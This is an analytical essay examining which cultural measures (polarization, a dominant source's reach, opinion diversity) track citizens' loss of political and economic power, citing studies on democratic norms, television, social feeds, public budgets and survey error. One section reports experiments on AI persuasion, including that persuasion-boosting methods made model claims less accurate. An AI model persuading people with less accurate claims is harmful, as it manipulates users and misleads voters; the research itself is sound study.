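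The model also leaves out the harm that division can cause, including political violence. Esteban and Ray's formula gives a rough idea of how much this omission could matter. For two equally cohesive groups that are a distance of 1 apart and fight only over policy, moving from an 80–20 split to a 70–30 split raises conflict intensity from 0.16 to 0.21. An elite that bore some of the harm would have less reason to divide its supporters.

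Under majority rule, then, the measure that matters is the distance between current support and 50%, compared with the elite's reach. An elite with a reach of 20 points controls the outcome when support is between 30% and 70%, and can't profitably change it outside that range. Prat's power index uses a similar comparison. By his formula, a source would need about 29% of the population's attention to turn a 70–30 defeat into a tie.

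The two models call for different measures because opinion affects power through different institutions in each. Where groups mobilise against one another, their sizes matter, and so do the distances between them if they are fighting over policy. Where a government needs a majority, the margin matters, and two populations with very different levels of polarization can be equally easy to steer. If a government no longer needed public support, the elite would have no reason to pay for persuasion, and changes in public opinion would no longer affect the government's choice of policy.

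## Which measure tracks the loss of political power?

Citizens have political power if a change in what they want can change what their government does or who runs it. A measure of culture tracks the loss of that power if people's control weakens when the measure changes. Nobody can test this on a whole country, so researchers have tested parts of it. Those who study polarization have examined whether divided voters stop punishing politicians who break democratic rules. To study alignment with a dominant source, researchers have looked at how far broadcasters, chatbots and social media feeds can shift opinions and votes. Research on diversity has tested whether people who share the same errors make worse decisions together.

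### Polarization and the price of breaking the rules

The risk of losing an election can deter a politician from, say, closing polling stations in the other party's strongholds, but only if some of that politician's own supporters would switch sides over it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, model the choice those supporters face. Voters dislike a candidate more as the squared distance between the candidate's policies and their own views grows, and they also dislike candidates who take undemocratic positions. Voters near the midpoint between the two platforms have little at stake in policy, so they choose whichever candidate is more democratic. They occupy a zone whose width is

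width = weight on democracy / (weight on policy × distance between platforms)

Polarization among either voters or candidates weakens the check. Suppose the weight on democracy is 0.24 times the weight on policy, and the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The zone is then 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 wide and runs from 0.2 to 0.8. It contains 60% of the evenly spread population A and nobody in population B, whose members all stand at 0 or 1. If the candidates move apart to 0.1 and 0.9, the zone shrinks to 0.3 and contains only the 20% of A at 0.5.

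The Esteban–Ray index (P) is only a rough guide to the size of this group. In population D, everyone is at 1, so P is zero, but the zone is also empty because everyone prefers the candidate at 0.7 strongly enough to overlook an undemocratic position.

In 2018, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 Americans to choose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They assigned each candidate's party, policies and personal details at random. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Over 21,604 choices, such a position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that Americans usually see, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. If the lost votes go to the opponent, a loss of that size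 defeats only candidates who would otherwise have won by less than seven points.

Party loyalty explains much of this leniency. When respondents chose between candidates from the two parties, 63.1% backed their own party's candidate if neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, and 54.8% still did if their own party's candidate had taken one. The undemocratic position therefore lost the candidate only about 13% of those supporters.

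Because Graham and Svolik randomized the candidates' policies, they could test directly whether distance between platforms matters. About 16% of respondents deserted the undemocratic candidate when the two candidates' policies were the same or their differences cancelled out, but far fewer did when the policies were as far apart as possible. The evidence on voters' own polarization is weaker because strong partisans, who were more lenient towards their own side, may differ from other people in many ways besides partisanship.

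Choosing between invented candidates has no consequences, so people may behave differently in a real election. Graham and Svolik studied a real case in Montana, where the Republican candidate Greg Gianforte assaulted a reporter the day before a special election for Congress in 2017. Many people had already voted by post. By comparing postal votes with votes cast on the day, Graham and Svolik found that voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. He won by 50.2% to 44.1%. The case fits the model, although voters who turned against Gianforte may have objected to the violence rather than to a threat to press freedom.

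In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) questions whether voters knowingly sacrifice democracy for policy. Voters may instead persuade themselves that behaviour which helps their side is democratic. Graham and Svolik asked respondents to rate the practices one to three weeks before the candidate experiment, and the vast majority recognised them as undemocratic. But the invented candidates in the experiment offered no excuses, while real politicians usually present a rule change as a defence of democracy.

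Ordinary opinion surveys would miss the loss of political power. Svolik points out in *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020) that standard questions do not show whether people would act on their democratic values when doing so would hurt their political interests.

### Does less dislike make people defend democracy?

If dislike of the other party causes people to tolerate rule-breaking, reducing the dislike should make them less tolerant of it. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) tested this in five experiments with more than 12,000 people in total. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a game with someone they believed supported the other party. That person either sent them a large sum of money, hoping to get some back, or sent nothing.

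Generous treatment made participants feel much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable about mixing with its supporters. It did not change their support for democratic norms, their loyalty to their own party's legislators, or how they reacted when they learned that their representative in Congress had voted against their views.

The game lasted minutes, whereas partisan hostility has built up over decades. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate effects and were better at reducing hostility than increasing it. Years of growing hostility could still do damage that a few friendly rounds cannot undo.

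A separate team reached a similar result with different methods. Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, asked people to think about a friend in the other party, or corrected their exaggerated beliefs about its supporters. According to Scientific American, in a study of 8,385 people, these exercises reduced dislike without reducing antidemocratic attitudes.

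A year later, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Americans. Of these treatments, 23 significantly reduced dislike of the other party, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, by up to 5.8 points, and four increased it.

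One treatment told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It reduced dislike by about ten points but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. The treatment that most reduced this support told people how few of the other party's supporters favoured such practices.

Across the 25 treatments, the effect on dislike correlated at only 0.25 with the effect on support for undemocratic practices, and at about zero with the effect on support for political violence. Academics who forecast the results had expected 0.46 for both.

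In the same data, however, treatments that reduced dislike also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party. That willingness matters more for political power than abstract approval of undemocratic practices does. In the control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 out of 100, but support for a candidate who engaged in them averaged 52.5. About two weeks after treatment, only 32% of the effect on dislike remained, along with 42% of the effect on support for undemocratic candidates and 7% of the effect on support for undemocratic practices.

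These results may not apply outside the United States. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes a 2026 study of nine democracies. Researchers told some participants that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common and asked them to name three similarities. In six countries, feelings towards supporters of the least-liked party warmed by three to ten points. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, people also became more supportive of democratic rights or of political compromise. In the United States they did not, and in Italy some attitudes got worse. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may be too high for a short exercise to reduce it.

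All of these experiments changed how people felt about one another but left their policy opinions largely unchanged. A modeller who calculates P from policy opinions therefore cannot use these experiments as evidence for or against P. The experiment on candidates' platforms is more relevant because it concerns distances between policies.

### Which comes first, polarization or democratic decline?

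Across countries, severe polarization and democratic decline often occur together. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) examined 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy became severely polarized, and found that 26 ended with a lower democracy rating. It used data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that relies heavily on country experts' judgement. An expert who thinks a country is in trouble may rate it as both more polarized and less democratic, which would strengthen the correlation.

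Even if polarization and democratic decline are correlated, the decline could be causing the polarization. If a government jails its opponents or takes over the courts, the opponents' supporters have good reason to hate it. Polarization then rises because democracy has already weakened, and reducing polarization would not restore the courts' independence.

Mehlhaff tried to establish whether polarization comes before or after democratic decline. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (2025) estimates polarization in 92 countries from 1971 to 2019, using more than 3.5 million survey interviews rather than experts' impressions. In the University of Chicago article *Does political polarization really undermine democracy*, Mehlhaff reports that rises in polarization had a negligible effect on democracy. Differences in opinion took more than a decade to have even a slight effect, and dislike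 between parties had virtually none. Declines in democracy, however, consistently predicted later rises in polarization.

Chong and Gradstein (2026), in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, find a different order. In V-Dem data for 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, polarization rises before democracies collapse and falls after countries become democratic. The two findings are compatible if decline happens in stages. A government may first weaken the courts, which divides the public, and abolish fair elections several years later. Polarization would then rise after the decline starts but before democracy collapses. The timing alone cannot show whether the collapse would have happened without polarization.

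Polarization can help citizens regain control. Gessler and Wunsch (2026), in *A new regime divide*, studied Hungary, where the Fidesz party had remodelled the political system since 2010. They found that feelings about other parties' supporters split between government and opposition, and that attitudes to liberal democracy formed the main dividing line. They argue that shared dislike of the government can unite opposition voters who disagree about policy. This raises P in the Esteban–Ray index, because two smaller groups have moved together opposite a large one. It also makes it easier to vote the government out, so a model that treated every rise in P as a loss of political power would mistake a gain for a loss in this case.

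### Broadcasters that changed votes

Television has provided several natural experiments, in which people's exposure to a channel depended on something unrelated to their politics.

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas that could receive NTV with similar areas that could not. They estimated that NTV reduced the government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined share by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. These estimates are valid only if signal coverage was unrelated to politics among otherwise similar areas. The government party was also only a few months old, so few voters can have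 had lasting loyalty to it, and an established party might have lost less.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the fact that Americans watch a cable channel more when it has a low channel number to estimate how Fox News affects voting. Where the channel's number led people to watch it for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was about 0.3 points higher. They then built a model in which viewers choose channels they agree with and gradually adopt those channels' views. According to the model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican vote by about 0.5 points in 2000 and 6.3 points in 2008. The 0.3-point estimate comes fairly directly from the data, while the 2008 figure depends on the model's assumptions about how years of viewing add up.

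A channel may affect how people vote without broadcasting political messages. Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network spread across Italy in the early 1980s, offering almost nothing but entertainment, and he first ran for office in 1994. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that his party did about one percentage point better in places that had received the network early, and that this advantage lasted for five elections. They also found that people who had watched the network as children were less politically engaged as adults and did worse on cognitive tests.

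Source distance would have been hard to apply to Mediaset in the 1980s. The network had no declared position on the questions that Italians would vote on in 1994, so a researcher could not have measured how close viewers' opinions were to the network's. The natural experiment measured the effect of exposure, which can be done without knowing the network's position.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

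Researchers can test the influence of chatbots more directly than that of television, because they can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot and what it argues for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports such an experiment with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Relative to a control group, models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

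Chatting with GPT-4.5 was about 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, but giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month.

Opinions about issues may be easier to move than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed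 the model's candidate moved around ten points. Americans had probably already heard more about their candidates, but the experiments do not show whether this explains the difference.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 follow-up to the *Science* study, compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

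In the follow-up, the AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI almost instantly produced replies of nearly 300 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent two further sessions training against it. The advantage may therefore be smaller where messages are short. It also extended to behaviour, at least for one cause. AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

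### From one conversation to a whole society

A ten-point effect in a trial means that the average rating moves by ten points among people who agreed to have the conversation, not that ten per cent of voters would change sides. For someone who starts at 50 and hears a case for the position at 100, a ten-point move corresponds to a weight of 0.2 on the source.

Suppose a fifth of the population has such a conversation. The average opinion moves by two points, so source responsiveness is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, responsiveness falls to 0.016 and the shift in average opinion to 0.8 points. A shift of that size could decide a close referendum, but it is well below the effect Enikolopov and colleagues found for NTV.

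This estimate may be too high or too low. It is too high if most people wouldn't sit through a political argument unless they were paid, or if opponents use equally persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that rival campaigns might not need a leading company's help. They raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o, by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

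The estimate is too low if the effects of consulting the same assistant every day build up over years, as Martin and Yurukoglu assume the effects of cable news do. The trials did not follow people for that long. The researchers also told the models to persuade, whereas an assistant that merely chose some facts over others could have a smaller effect per conversation, but in many more conversations. Any advantage to one side would then depend more on the size of its model's audience than on how persuasive the model was.

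### Experiments with the feed on X

Social media feeds influence people by selecting what they see. A field experiment on X gives the clearest evidence so far that this can change political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

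Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several topics, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Dislike between parties and the party that people said they supported did not change significantly, so a modeller who tracked only polarization would have missed this shift.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists afterwards. Responsiveness can therefore differ by direction. A platform may change opinions by introducing an algorithm but fail to restore them by removing it. The experiment covered active users of one platform in one country and measured opinions rather than votes.

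People can also change polarization deliberately by redesigning feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in 1,256 people's feeds on X. Over ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, showing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100, and showing more cooled them by a similar amount. Because such feelings are only weakly linked to democratic norms, a two-point change on its own is weak evidence of a change in political power.

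Where researchers run the experiment also matters. VoxDev's research review *Political Polarisation* (2025) concludes that the direct effects of social media on polarization vary across settings.

### Why shared errors weaken a majority

The usual argument for diversity is that a large group can judge well even if its members judge badly, because their errors cancel out. Suppose that each person's estimate of some quantity has variance σ² around the true value. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If the errors of every pair of people have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

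σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

This equals the variance that a smaller number of independent people would produce:

effective number of independent voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,001 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of voters is 1,001/101, or about 10. A million voters with the same correlation also count as about 10, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of voters grows.

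Correlation between voters' choices can make a majority much less likely to be right. If each voter has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority of 1,001 independent voters is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the correlation between any two voters' choices is 0.1, the majority is right only about 62% of the time, assuming the number of correct votes roughly follows a bell curve.

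Shared errors are even more harmful when they come from a single source. Suppose that each voter has a 32% chance of copying one source and otherwise decides independently, and that the source, like the voters, is right 55% of the time. The correlation between any two voters is 0.32², or about 0.1. About 69% of voters are right when the source is right, and about 37% are right when it is wrong. The majority of 1,001 voters therefore always matches the source, and is right no more often than a single voter.

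In this example, the source decides the outcome once noticeably more than 9% of voters copy it. The arithmetic is the same as in Prat's power index, where a source needs about 9% of attention to turn a 55–45 result into a tie.

Opinion entropy changes only slightly. It is 0.99 bits when independent voters split 55–45. With the source, it is 0.89 bits when the source is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. Entropy measures the spread of opinions on one question, so it does not capture correlated error, which appears only over many questions, when the same people are repeatedly wrong together. Low entropy can also be harmless, since independent people will agree if the evidence is clear.

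In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and let them revise their estimates several times. When students saw others' estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate.

In a reply, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), Farrell reanalysed the data and found that individual students' estimates had improved on average. The two results are consistent, because people with poor estimates can benefit by moving towards the group's average even if that average gets no better.

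Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that groups can also become more accurate. They placed 1,360 people in online groups with different patterns of connection. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate even as people's estimates converged, because those who started closer to the truth revised their answers less. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the group moved towards that answer, and its accuracy improved or worsened depending on whether this pulled it towards the truth.

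Estimates converged under both patterns, so a measure of diversity would fall in both. The patterns differed in how much influence one person had over the rest. This supports using source responsiveness as the measure, rather than treating every fall in diversity as damage. The evidence is limited because these questions had correct answers, whereas many political disputes are about whose interests should prevail, which a more accurate average does not settle.

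### Changed opinions and lost power

People can change their minds without losing power, since they may have learned something. The simple model of influence, x = (1 − w)b + ws, helps to separate learning from losing power. Suppose government policy follows average opinion, x. If the views people would hold independently, b, move by one unit while the source's position, s, stays fixed, policy moves by only 1 − w. If the weight on the source, w, is 0.2, people have lost a fifth of their control over policy to whoever sets the source's position.

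This applies only if the source sets its position independently of the public. If a newspaper always adjusts its position to match its readers' independent views, then s = b, and policy follows those views exactly, whatever the value of w. A model therefore needs to include how much the source responds to the public as well as how much the public responds to the source.

NTV had a large effect on votes, but it also gave voters information they could use against the people in office. Without it, all of Russians' national television news would have come from channels that were not independent of the government. A modeller who equated influence with disempowerment would wrongly conclude that Russians lost power by watching NTV. In 2001, the state-controlled company Gazprom took over the channel. Viewers might have trusted NTV as much after the takeover as before, even though their trust now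 helped the government instead of helping them check its power.

Polarization can reduce citizens' control without changing anyone's opinion about policy, because politicians can break more rules when fewer of their supporters will desert them. A sufficiently influential source could also cancel the electoral penalty for an undemocratic position by bringing in as many votes as the position loses. The 3.5-point penalty that Graham and Svolik found in realistic contests is smaller than both NTV's effect on the government party's vote and the modelled effect of Fox News in 2008. The estimates come from different countries and elections, so this comparison shows only that the effects are of similar size.

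For now, source responsiveness has the strongest evidence, because it is the only candidate that researchers have linked to large numbers of real votes using near-random changes in exposure. The evidence for polarization comes mainly from hypothetical choices and from correlations between countries, where causation may run in the other direction. The argument for diversity as a measure rests on arithmetic and on experiments with factual questions.

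The broadcaster studies show that a source can change who wins an election, but even they do not show that governments then did less of what citizens wanted. To test that, researchers need data on what governments did afterwards, such as whom they taxed and where they spent money.

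## Which measure tracks the loss of economic power?

People have economic power if they can earn an income from work, buy what they need with it, and influence taxes, public spending and regulation. A company can replace its clerks with software without changing anybody's mind, so wages could collapse while every measure of culture stayed the same. Opinions matter more for the political response, because voters can tax the company and spend the money on schools, hospitals or cash payments. Opinions can also affect whom people are willing to hire and trade with.

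### Diversity and public spending

Alesina, Baqir and Easterly (1999), in *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions*, model a town that votes on a public good such as a school system. Residents vote first on how much to spend and then on which type of good to buy, for example which languages the schools teach in. The median voter's favourite type wins the second vote, so residents know during the first how far the chosen type will be from the one they want.

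In a simple version of the model, a resident's benefit from spending g is √g × (1 − l), where l is the distance between the resident's favourite type and the median voter's. Each unit of spending costs the resident one unit of tax. The resident therefore wants spending to rise until one more unit brings a benefit of exactly one:

preferred spending = [(1 − l) / 2]²

The town spends the amount preferred by the resident at the median distance from the median voter. If everyone agrees, as in populations C and D, that distance is 0 and spending is 0.25. In the evenly spread population A, the distance is 0.25 and spending falls to 0.14. If 40% of people are at 0, 20% at 0.5 and 40% at 1, the distance is 0.5 and spending is 0.06. This town is less diverse than A, with a fractionalization of 0.64 against 0.8, but it spends less than half as much.

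Alesina and colleagues call the median distance an indicator of polarization, but it can differ sharply from the Esteban–Ray index. If 51% of residents are at 0 and 49% at 1, the median voter is at 0 and most residents get exactly what they want. The town spends 0.25, as much as it would if everyone agreed, although P is almost as high as in population B. The other 49% pay the same tax for something worthless to them.

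Testing the theory therefore requires a measure of distance from the median voter. But Alesina and colleagues used fractionalization, calculated from five racial categories in the US census. They had no data on what residents wanted, and argued that race was a reasonable substitute because American disputes over public services often followed racial lines.

One of their examples is Prince George's County in Maryland, which capped its property tax in 1978 after becoming much more diverse. Neighbouring Montgomery County, with a larger white majority, repeatedly rejected such limits. Montgomery's residents were only 47% richer, but the county collected 2.4 times as much local school revenue per pupil.

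The full data covered 1,020 cities, 304 metropolitan areas and 1,386 counties, mostly in 1990. Alesina and colleagues adjusted for income, population, education, inequality and age. In cities, a one-standard-deviation rise in fractionalization (0.17) went with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in the share of the budget spent on roads, which averaged 11%. The share for sewers and rubbish collection fell by a similar amount, and the share for police rose by about 1.7 points. In metropolitan areas, the same rise in fractionalization went with a fall of about three points in the share for education.

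Governments in more diverse cities spent more overall. The same rise in fractionalization was associated with about $54 more total spending per resident, compared with an average of $876. Alesina and colleagues suspected that some of the extra money paid for favours to particular groups, but they had no direct evidence of this.

These are comparisons between places, and diverse places differ from others in many ways. When Alesina and colleagues looked at changes within counties between 1960 and 1990, the link between diversity and spending on education and roads disappeared once they included all their adjustments. They gave this result little weight, partly because fractionalization in a typical county had changed by only 0.04 in thirty years, too little for a sensitive test. That is a fair defence, but the causal claim still depends on how well they adjusted for other differences between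 places.

Modellers should be even more careful about applying the result to opinions. Nearly all the places studied had white majorities, and Alesina and colleagues concluded that these majorities voted for fewer shared services as minorities grew. A town whose residents are all of the same race but divided among five views on taxation would have high opinion entropy and zero racial fractionalization.

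The effect may also depend on the groups' history. *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development* (Artiles, 2026) studies Peruvian parishes to see whether past trade between ethnic groups helped mixed societies function. It also cites recent research in which the benefits of diversity tend to appear locally.

### When opinions line up with ethnic groups

*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) measures people's values directly, using surveys from 76 countries, to test whether ethnic diversity is a good guide to cultural diversity, as many economists had assumed.

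*Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), a summary for general readers by the same economists, defines cultural fractionalization as the average fractionalization of a country's answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about norms, values and attitudes. The correlation between cultural and ethnic fractionalization was zero. Egypt and Pakistan have many ethnic groups but little cultural diversity, while Germany and South Korea have few ethnic groups but a lot of cultural diversity.

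Desmet and colleagues also measured overlap, the share of cultural variation that lies between ethnic groups:

overlap = (cultural fractionalization of the country − average within its groups) / cultural fractionalization of the country

Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, and half the population thinks children should be obedient. Cultural fractionalization on this question is 0.5. If half of each group holds that view, fractionalization within each group is also 0.5, and the overlap between ethnicity and culture is 0. If everyone in one group holds it and nobody in the other does, fractionalization within each group is 0 and the overlap is 1.

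The average overlap was only 0.012. In the two-group example, the overlap would be about this size if 55% of one group and 45% of the other agreed with the statement. Ethnicity is therefore a very weak predictor of people's values in most countries, which undermines using ethnic data as a substitute for data on opinions.

Although overlap was small, it predicted outcomes better than diversity did. A rise of one standard deviation in overlap increased the probability of civil conflict by 17%. Countries with more overlap also provided fewer public goods and were less developed. Ethnic diversity had no effect of its own on any of these outcomes, and cultural diversity, if anything, made conflict less likely. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, by contrast, found that ethnic fractionalization predicts conflict, so the results evidently depend on the choice of countries, groups and adjustments.

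The direction of cause is uncertain here too. Desmet and colleagues report that the link between values and ethnicity has almost vanished in rich democracies and remains stronger in poor societies of sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Shared schools and workplaces could make different groups' values more alike. If so, poor public services would cause overlap between ethnicity and values as well as result from it.

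Overlap is the ethnic counterpart of party sorting, so it cannot be measured from the opinion distribution alone. A source that told each ethnic group something different could in principle raise overlap without changing opinion entropy, the consensus fraction or P.

### Can inequality and polarization feed each other?

Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2020), in *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, describe how a widening gap between rich and poor could make people withdraw from other groups, although in a democracy the gap might be expected to correct itself because more voters would gain from redistribution. In their model, dealing with people from other groups can be more rewarding but is also riskier, and not everyone can bear the risk.

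Suppose a deal within a person's own group succeeds 90% of the time and pays 10, while a deal with another group succeeds 60% of the time and pays 20. The deal within the group pays 9 on average and the deal with the other group pays 12, so a person with savings should deal with the other group. But a person who will be evicted if the deal fails has a 40% chance of eviction with the other group and a 10% chance within their own, and may sensibly choose the safer deal. A recession puts more people in this position, and rising inequality can do the same to people at the bottom even if average income is stable.

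This withdrawal then lowers incomes. In the example, everyone who switches to the safer deal earns a quarter less on average. In the model, society becomes poorer because people give up valuable exchanges with other groups (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Greater poverty leaves more people unable to take risks, so more of them withdraw.

According to *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, favouring one's own group can spread to the whole population and persist after the conditions that caused it have reversed. One possible reason is that people who favour their own group reject more offers from outsiders. With the invented numbers, once fewer than 45% of deals between groups succeed, such deals pay less on average than deals within a group, so even rich people have no reason to try them.

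The model shows that such a loop is possible, but it does not measure how strong either half is in a real country. Stewart told PsyPost that the major question was still how the feedback between polarization, governance and inequality plays out (*New research shows how economic inequality can provoke polarization*, 2020).

The studies of public goods offer some indirect support. Alesina and colleagues found that cities with more income inequality spent a smaller share of their budgets on roads, even after adjusting for racial diversity. This fits the idea that inequality weakens cooperation, though they did not measure polarization. The closest evidence for the return path, from division to economic loss, is the association between overlap and lower development, but neither this nor the finding on roads tests the loop.

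In Stewart and colleagues' model, people become polarized when they stop dealing with other groups, which they could do without changing their views on any policy. If we calculated P from policy opinions, it would not measure this kind of polarization. Data on hiring, trade or friendship between groups would measure it better than a survey about taxes.

### Fox News and local budgets

The causal evidence that a dominant source affects economic policy is much stronger. In *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government*, Ash and Galletta (2023) found that exposure to Fox News reduced the revenue and spending of American local governments. They used differences between places in Fox News's channel number, as Martin and Yurukoglu did in their study of votes.

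Cable companies mostly numbered channels in the order they joined the system, and seldom changed the numbers afterwards. In an earlier draft, Galletta and Ash (2019) checked whether the numbers might still reflect local politics. They looked at the numbers given to Fox News and its liberal competitor MSNBC, and found no relationship with counties' 1992 budgets, past Republican vote or the population features that predict fiscal policy. They also found no related trend in budgets before the two channels launched in 1996.

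The effect on budgets was modest. Across the 2,521 counties in the online appendix to Galletta and Ash's published study, a Fox News channel number one standard deviation higher (about 12 places) was associated with about 1.2% more local revenue per person and 1.4% more spending in 2007, because fewer people watched. At the average budget, that is about $50 more revenue and $60 more spending per resident a year. The difference in viewing was also small. PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* describes a later study in which one standard deviation in channel position was equivalent to 22 minutes of viewing a month.

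Votes on tax policy in Texas suggest that Fox News changed what people wanted. In the 2019 draft, Galletta and Ash examined three proposals from 2007 to limit or reduce taxes. A one-standard-deviation advantage in channel position for Fox News over MSNBC raised support for them by nearly two percentage points. It had no such effect on tax proposals in 1997, when both channels were new, so the 2007 result probably doesn't just reflect better positions for Fox News in conservative counties.

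Changed opinions may be only part of the explanation. The draft found no effect on who won mayoral elections, but the published version reports that Fox News shifted voters' preferences, improved local Republicans' chances and changed what politicians campaigned on. A model in which public opinion directly sets the budget would leave out the role of candidates and campaigns.

Whether residents lost economic power is also debatable. Taxpayers kept more of their money, and Ash and Galletta found evidence that private providers made up for the reduced public services. People who could not afford a private school or clinic would have gained less from this. The channel number had no detectable effect on total wages, and the estimate is precise enough to make a change of much more than 1% unlikely.

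### From cable news to AI

None of these studies measures a loss of economic power to AI, but source responsiveness has the best support by analogy. Ash and Galletta used nearly accidental differences in exposure to trace the effect of a source's reach through to public budgets. The evidence on diversity mostly concerns race and ethnicity, and the feedback between inequality and polarization is still largely theoretical.

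Experiments with chatbots cover an earlier part of the same chain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed that a short conversation can shift opinions on many British political issues, but they did not test whether those shifts affected tax or spending decisions. A study like Ash and Galletta's would require an assistant that some places used more than others for reasons unrelated to politics, perhaps because it came installed on their schools' computers. If everyone got the same assistant at the same time, there would be no less-exposed places to compare.

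A source's economic importance could grow even if its influence on opinion did not. Suppose a source reduces public payments by 1.4%, the size of the change in local spending. People who get a fifth of their income from the state would lose about 0.3% of their income. If AI had taken over most paid work and they got four-fifths of their income from the state, the kind of dependence Kulveit and colleagues warn about, they would lose about 1.1%.

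## Can surveys and election returns estimate these measures?

For a single question with a few fixed answers, a survey of 1,000 people gives good estimates of entropy, fractionalization and the consensus fraction. The estimates get worse when researchers combine several questions or compare surveys that offered different answers. Source distance is even harder to estimate, because researchers must also establish the source's position. In online surveys, some of the answers may now come from AI systems.

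### Entropy and the number of answer patterns

A sample misses rare opinions, so entropy calculated from a sample is too low on average. La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, give the approximate size of the error:

bias ≈ −(K − 1) / 2N nats

N is the number of respondents, K is the number of answer patterns found in the population, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. With one five-point question and 1,000 respondents, the entropy estimate is too low by 4/2,000 = 0.002 nats, which is negligible.

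The error becomes serious when a researcher tests whether opinions on different subjects are merging into a few combinations, because the researcher must then treat each person's answers to all the questions as one pattern. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns, so the formula gives an error of about 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits out of a possible 10. The formula is only rough here because it assumes that respondents greatly outnumber patterns. If all 1,024 patterns were equally common, the average error would be about 0.59 nats. La Torre and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error, which is 0.70 nats here.

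This error matters more than a constant one would because it changes with the sample size. If the sample shrank from 2,000 people to 1,000, measured entropy would fall by about 0.3 nats in the example with equally common patterns, and the country would seem to be growing more uniform. Shrinking samples are a realistic worry because fewer people now agree to take part in surveys. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the response rate of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024.

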